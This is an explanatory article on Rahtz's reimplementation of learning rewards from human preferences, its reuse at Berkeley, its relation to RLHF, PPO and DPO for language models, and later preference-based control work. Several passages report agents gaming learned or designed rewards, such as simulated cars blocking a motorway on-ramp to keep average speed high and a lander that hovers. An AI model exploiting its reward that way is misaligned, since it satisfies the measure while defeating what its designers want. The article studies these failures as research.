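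Rahtz used a single predictor and reports no test of this kind, so it could have this weakness without the Enduro video showing it. There are reasons to think the weakness would be mild. His first 500 comparisons were about random driving, so the predictor saw how a beginner drives. When Ibarz and colleagues froze their reward models, new agents did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, but Ibarz and colleagues report no such collapse for Enduro or Pong. A memorised reward is good enough for someone who only wants an agent that drives well in this version of Enduro, but it becomes a problem if they want to reuse the reward with a different agent or track.

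Rahtz's Pong results also hint that the reward predictor did more than memorise. The game gives a point only when the ball gets past a paddle, and the synthetic preferences depended only on points. Yet his graphs seemed to show a small positive predicted reward whenever the agent hit the ball. This could happen because an agent that has just hit the ball is less likely to lose a point in the next second, so clips with hits win more comparisons. Such a reward is easier to learn from because the agent gets credit sooner, and Rahtz wondered whether preferences could be used to produce helpful rewards automatically.

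He said only that it looked this way. A reward for hitting the ball can backfire, since an agent can earn more of it by prolonging the rally than by winning the point. Ibarz and colleagues found that human feedback on Pong was clearly worse than synthetic feedback, and they blamed this on people's attempts to encourage helpful behaviour along the way.

### Was it good training?

Rahtz took on the project to become a better researcher, but looking back, he thought it had improved his engineering much more. He had become better at recognising common mistakes in reinforcement learning code, improved the way he worked, and learned a lot about programs whose parts run at the same time. But he thought the harder part of research was finding ideas that are both interesting and concrete enough to try, and eight months of debugging somebody else's idea had given him little practice at that. He suspected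 that reading influential papers and writing critical summaries of them would have helped more. He suggested that someone who wants both skills find an interesting paper with clean code and build an extension to it.

Achiam, who lists Rahtz's essay among his references, is more enthusiastic about implementation. He tells newcomers to write as many of the core algorithms as they can from scratch, and calls this by far the best way to understand how they work. He also thinks it leads to research ideas, because someone who has rebuilt a method knows where it fails.

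Rahtz and Achiam disagree less than it seems, because Achiam has much smaller projects in mind. His exercises are single algorithms, most of which fit in a few hundred lines, and he warns that a beginner who starts with too many moving parts can lose weeks to debugging. Rahtz's project had a reinforcement learning algorithm, a second network and a person all working at once, and he too advises choosing papers with few moving parts. They still disagree about whether rebuilding a method teaches people to have ideas of their own, and both argue only from experience and opinion.

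The case is stronger for engineering jobs. 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), a careers guide, recommends Rahtz's essay to software engineers who want to know whether they would enjoy the daily work. It also describes Daniel Ziegler, who spent about six full-time weeks studying reinforcement learning with a housemate. They read 20 to 30 papers and implemented a handful of algorithms, spending 2 to 10 days on each. OpenAI's safety team then hired him as a machine learning engineer. Ziegler is one success chosen by the guide, and he already had strong software skills. He later wished he had spent a little more of the time on concepts and mathematics.

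## Reuse of the code and its relation to later RLHF

### The Berkeley version

The best-documented reuse of Rahtz's code was at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at UC Berkeley. The center had supported his 2019 work on Lunar Lander, co-written with three Berkeley researchers. According to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects, the center copied the repository on 13 November 2019. Cody Wild did most of the restructuring in spring 2020.

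Rahtz wrote his program to reproduce three results, so he built three environments and one version of A2C into it. Anyone who wanted to use preferences with another game or a newer algorithm had to rework the code first. Wild moved the method into a wrapper for Gym, OpenAI's standard interface between agents and environments. In Gym, the learning algorithm sends an action to the environment and gets back an observation and a reward. The wrapper passes the action on, saves the observation for the next clip, and returns the predictor's reward in place of the game's. Because both rewards have the same format, any Gym-compatible algorithm can learn from preferences without changes.

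The Berkeley README lists two more goals: letting the wrapper accept images of any size, and letting training start from a policy already trained by reinforcement learning or by imitating a person. A better starting policy could help in games that need a lot of exploration, because the person comparing clips would see more useful ones from the beginning. Users can also load a trained reward predictor and keep it fixed, as McKinney and colleagues did when testing whether learned rewards could train new agents.

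This version still consists mostly of Rahtz's code and lacks the features he left out. Its predictor still needs pixels as input, so for a robot that provides only joint angles, the user would have to supply a picture of it.

The center last changed its copy in July 2021. No known paper reports experiments run with either version, so it is hard to say how much research the wrapper supported. The center also maintains the imitation library, whose preference module follows the 2017 algorithm.

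### A learner's account, and the code today

Some people have read Rahtz's essay without ever running his code. One maths and physics graduate, who spent a summer learning reinforcement learning, read it along with Achiam's guide and found both very useful. The graduate then implemented DQN, an older Atari algorithm, for Pong. This took at least 19 hours, much of it spent on tasks other than the algorithm itself, including over an hour installing an Atari emulator before discovering that Gym already included Pong. The agent learned nothing in an eight-hour overnight run. It began returning the ball after the graduate raised the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, from 0.99 to 0.999, but it still lost most games after three million frames.

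The original program is now awkward to install. According to Rahtz's README, it needs TensorFlow 1, which requires Python 3.7 or below. Python's developers stopped supporting version 3.7 in June 2023. Users have to install TensorFlow by hand, either version 1.15 or, if that causes problems, version 1.6.0, which Rahtz used. An undated SourcePulse page lists 325 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) for the repository and a last change three years earlier.

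### Why the lunar lander hovered

Rahtz's next project dealt with a weakness of the 2017 method, which gives the person no control over which behaviour they compare. His 2019 interface for Lunar Lander first trains four simple skills: steadying the descent, flying left, flying right, and dropping with the engines off. To demonstrate a landing, the person watches short simulated clips of what each skill would do next and picks the best. The game continues from the end of the chosen clip, and the person picks again.

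Each pick also gives a set of comparisons, because the person has preferred one clip to the others from the same position. Rahtz and colleagues trained a reward predictor on these comparisons, using a method based on the 2017 paper, and then trained a policy on the predicted rewards. The policy landed in over 90% of episodes after eight demonstrated episodes, which took about 15 minutes of human time, and 90 minutes of training.

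The baseline, the 2017 method with randomly chosen clips, learned to land in only one run out of three. It probably hovered in the other two because the early clips showed crashes, so the person could teach the predictor that crashing is bad, and hovering avoids a crash. Once the agent hovers all the time, both clips in every pair show a hovering craft, so the person's answers can't teach the predictor that landing would be better.

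The comparison somewhat favours the interface, because the 15 minutes of human time given to each method excludes the hour or so spent beforehand defining the four skills. But it isn't clear that an extra hour would have made the baseline work if the person had spent it comparing one hovering craft with another.

### Feedback on things that haven't happened

In 2022 Rahtz was first author of a DeepMind paper that tested ReQueST, a method in which people judge dangerous behaviour before the agent has tried it. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has to fall off a cliff to learn to avoid it. With ReQueST, the falls happen in a learned simulator, a neural network that predicts what the agent would see after each action. Earlier work had tested the method only in simple 2D environments with feedback from a program. Rahtz and colleagues used feedback from people and a 3D environment with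 three apples for the agent to eat, one of them behind a gate.

1. Twenty contractors each spent eight hours exploring the arena while trying to stay safe. Their 160 hours of play trained the simulator.
2. Contractors watched simulated clips and drew a curve for each one, showing how good every moment was on a scale from −1 to 1. This took 10 hours and trained the reward model. The first 500 clips showed random actions. Another 200 showed actions chosen to get the highest or lowest predicted reward, which helps to expose the reward model's mistakes.
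3. In the real arena, the program simulates 128 random courses of action, each 100 steps long. The agent carries out the first 50 steps of the one with the highest predicted reward, and the program then plans again.

In the version with a cliff edge, ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than a standard algorithm, which needed more than 900 falls even in the best case. All of ReQueST's training falls were mistakes by the contractors who explored the arena. But the safer agent performed somewhat worse, eating two of the three apples on average, while the standard agent ate all three.

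The curves carry much more information than a choice between two clips, and the agent needed that information. When contractors only labelled moments as good, unsafe or neutral, the agent ate barely one apple per episode. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple, so the reward model had almost nothing to learn from. A similar problem occurred in Lunar Lander.

The curves didn't describe the whole task either. Contractors drew them according to the distance to the nearest apple, so the best policy would have been to walk up to an apple and stand there. The researchers added a hand-written bonus of 100 points for eating the apple.

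### What changed with language models

The use of human feedback to train language models grew out of the 2017 paper. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, lists Christiano and colleagues first among its sources for the method. No known source shows that Rahtz's code contributed to this development.

RLHF for language models uses the same loss on pairs as Rahtz did, but nearly everything else in the setup is different. His policy started out acting at random, whereas a language model has already learned to write from a huge amount of text, and developers have usually trained it on example answers written by people. The first responses that people compare are therefore mostly sensible, so training is less likely to get stuck as it did with the lunar lander.

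In later RLHF for language models, people compare two responses to the same prompt, so the comparisons can't show whether one prompt deserves higher scores than another. Rahtz's clips, by contrast, could come from quite different moments of a game. The language model's reward model also usually gives one score to the whole response, whereas his predictor scored every timestep.

The starting model also gives developers something to stay close to. During training, usually with a policy gradient algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), they subtract a penalty from the reward. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the policy $\pi$ gets

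$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the new policy is 1,000 times as likely as the starting model to give some response, the penalty is about 0.7 points. This discourages the policy from drifting towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. Rahtz had no use for such a penalty, since there is no point in keeping an Enduro driver close to random steering.

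In later RLHF, labels usually arrive in batches, while in Rahtz's program they arrived one by one as the agent trained. The 2017 paper's finding that agents do badly if all the labels come at the start is still somewhat relevant. According to the survey, Anthropic retrained its models about once a week on fresh feedback, and people rated the results substantially higher.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, does without a separate reward predictor. It relies on a mathematical fact about the penalised objective. If a policy is optimal for some reward, that reward must equal

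$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses the difference between two rewards, so $c(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, with $y_w$ as the preferred response and $y_l$ as the other:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

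Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, without a reward predictor or a reinforcement learning loop. The cancellation works because both responses have the same prompt, so this formula wouldn't apply directly to two clips from different moments of a race. Basic DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs. The online version tested in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) draws both responses from the policy as it trains, much as the 2017 method keeps drawing new clips.

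### Rebuilding OpenAI's language-model code

Others have since attempted similar reproductions with language models. Huang, Liu and von Werra, in *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), rebuilt OpenAI's 2019 code for training a language model on preferences and tried to match its learning curves. A successor, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), describes a reproduction of OpenAI's later work on summarising posts.

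One detail that mattered was the implementation of Adam, the optimiser that decides how far to move each weight. OpenAI's code used the TensorFlow 1 machine learning library, and the new version used the PyTorch library. Both versions of Adam divide each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size plus a small constant, $\varepsilon$, but they add the constant at different points. With the usual settings, this makes TensorFlow's constant effectively about 32 times larger on the first step. If $\varepsilon$ and a weight's gradient are both 0.00001, PyTorch moves the weight by half the learning rate, and TensorFlow moves it by about 3% of the learning rate. Huang and his co-authors found that PyTorch's version changed the policy too aggressively early in training, and they wrote a copy of TensorFlow's Adam to match the original.

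This resembles Rahtz's bugs in that nothing crashes and the algorithm looks correct on paper. Normalisation was also needed again, but it was easier. OpenAI's code rescales the reward model so that its scores for the starting model's responses have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model then stays fixed while the policy trains, so the code doesn't need the kind of running estimate that took up so much of Rahtz's time.

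Language models also bring problems that Atari doesn't have. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns about responses that get cut off. If this happens regularly, the reward model has to score text unlike anything in its training data, and its scores become unpredictable.

### Later versions for games

*DIY RLHF*, a project by the software company AE Studio, returned to Atari with a program for a single user. In Rahtz's program, the agent and the predictor keep training if the person takes a break, and they may overfit to the old answers. AE Studio's program runs one stage at a time. It waits for the person to label a whole batch, trains the reward model on that batch for a fixed time, and then trains the agent, which produces the next batch.

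The training code is under 600 lines long, and balancing a pole on a cart took less than 30 minutes of labelling and training. In Pong, the agent did less well. It stayed near the bottom of the screen, where it was fairly good at hitting the ball, and lost the point whenever the ball came through the top half. AE Studio thought more training would have fixed this but didn't try it. The habit could also come from the learned reward, in which case longer training might only strengthen it.

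A 2021 Minecraft contest produced a clearer failure. One team, NotYourRL, built its entry on the method of Ibarz and colleagues but ran short of time and replaced human judgements with fixed rules. These ranked clips of human play above clips of the agent, the agent's clips above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the reward model predicted more than 80% of these preferences correctly on all four tasks, yet the agents didn't visibly improve. The team left the reward model out and came third with agents trained only by imitation. A network can probably tell a person's play from a bot's without learning what makes a good waterfall, which was one of the tasks.

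### Preference-based control in 2025 and 2026

Most research on learning control from preferences still takes place in simulation, but some has been tested on real machines. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025), Merk, Geles and colleagues trained policies in simulation to fly powerloops (vertical loops) and other stunts, then used them to fly a real drone without further training.

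Their method uses an ensemble of reward predictors, which Rahtz did without. Each predictor outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the reward at every timestep. If the totals for two clips have means $m_1$ and $m_2$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the probability that the first clip wins is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With means of 3 and 1 and standard deviations of 1, this gives 0.92. If the standard deviations are 4, it gives only 0.64, so the model can favour a clip without being sure. The method also adds random noise to the agent's reward, with more noise where the predictors disagree, to encourage exploration. Before each round of retraining, it resets the predictor that did worst on the newest preferences.

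With 1,000 synthetic preferences, the drone reached 88.4% of the score of a policy trained directly on a hand-written reward, compared with 55.2% for a standard preference method. Merk and colleagues also tested the parts one at a time on a simulated walking robot. The score rose from 719 to 778 with the new loss and to 829 with the noise, while resetting predictors lowered it to 815. With three runs per version and a spread of over 40 points, these differences could be due to chance.

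The 88.4% measures how well the method recovers the hand-written reward, because the synthetic preferences came from that reward. When people compared flights, they agreed with the hand-written reward only 60.7% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. A policy could therefore score higher on this reward and still fly in a way that people like less. This is a good reason to use human preferences for stunts, and Merk and colleagues trained a powerloop on 1,000 choices by a person.

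A hand-written reward may still be a useful starting point. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's reward and use preferences to learn a correction to it. In one of their tests, the designer's reward for self-driving cars is the average speed of traffic. The cars learn to block a motorway on-ramp, which keeps the main road fast by stopping other cars from joining.

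The method compares this behaviour with that of a reference policy, which here imitates human drivers. If the human-like driving is preferred but the designer's reward ranks it lower, the correction could fix the ranking by raising the reward for human-like driving or by lowering it for blocking the ramp. A term in the loss discourages changing the reward for the preferred behaviour, so the correction mostly lowers the reward for blocking. Another term discourages changes wherever the designer's reward already agrees with the preferences. Both terms fade over time in case the designer's reward was wrong in other ways.

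Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this on traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and a small grid world, with three runs of each. It matched or beat every alternative, including a version of the 2017 method that learns the reward from scratch. After two rounds of corrections, it was well ahead in every test except traffic, where it was level with the 2017 method. It worked even with a random reference policy. Penalising distance from the reference policy, as language-model training does, worked less well here because these reference policies weren't good enough to stay close to.

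All the preferences in these tests were synthetic and compared whole episodes. An insulin episode lasts 5,760 steps, and a person would probably find two of those harder to compare than two one-second clips of Pong. The repaired rewards could reliably train new policies from scratch, but in the insulin test, training a policy for longer than the method did while correcting the reward eventually made the policy worse.
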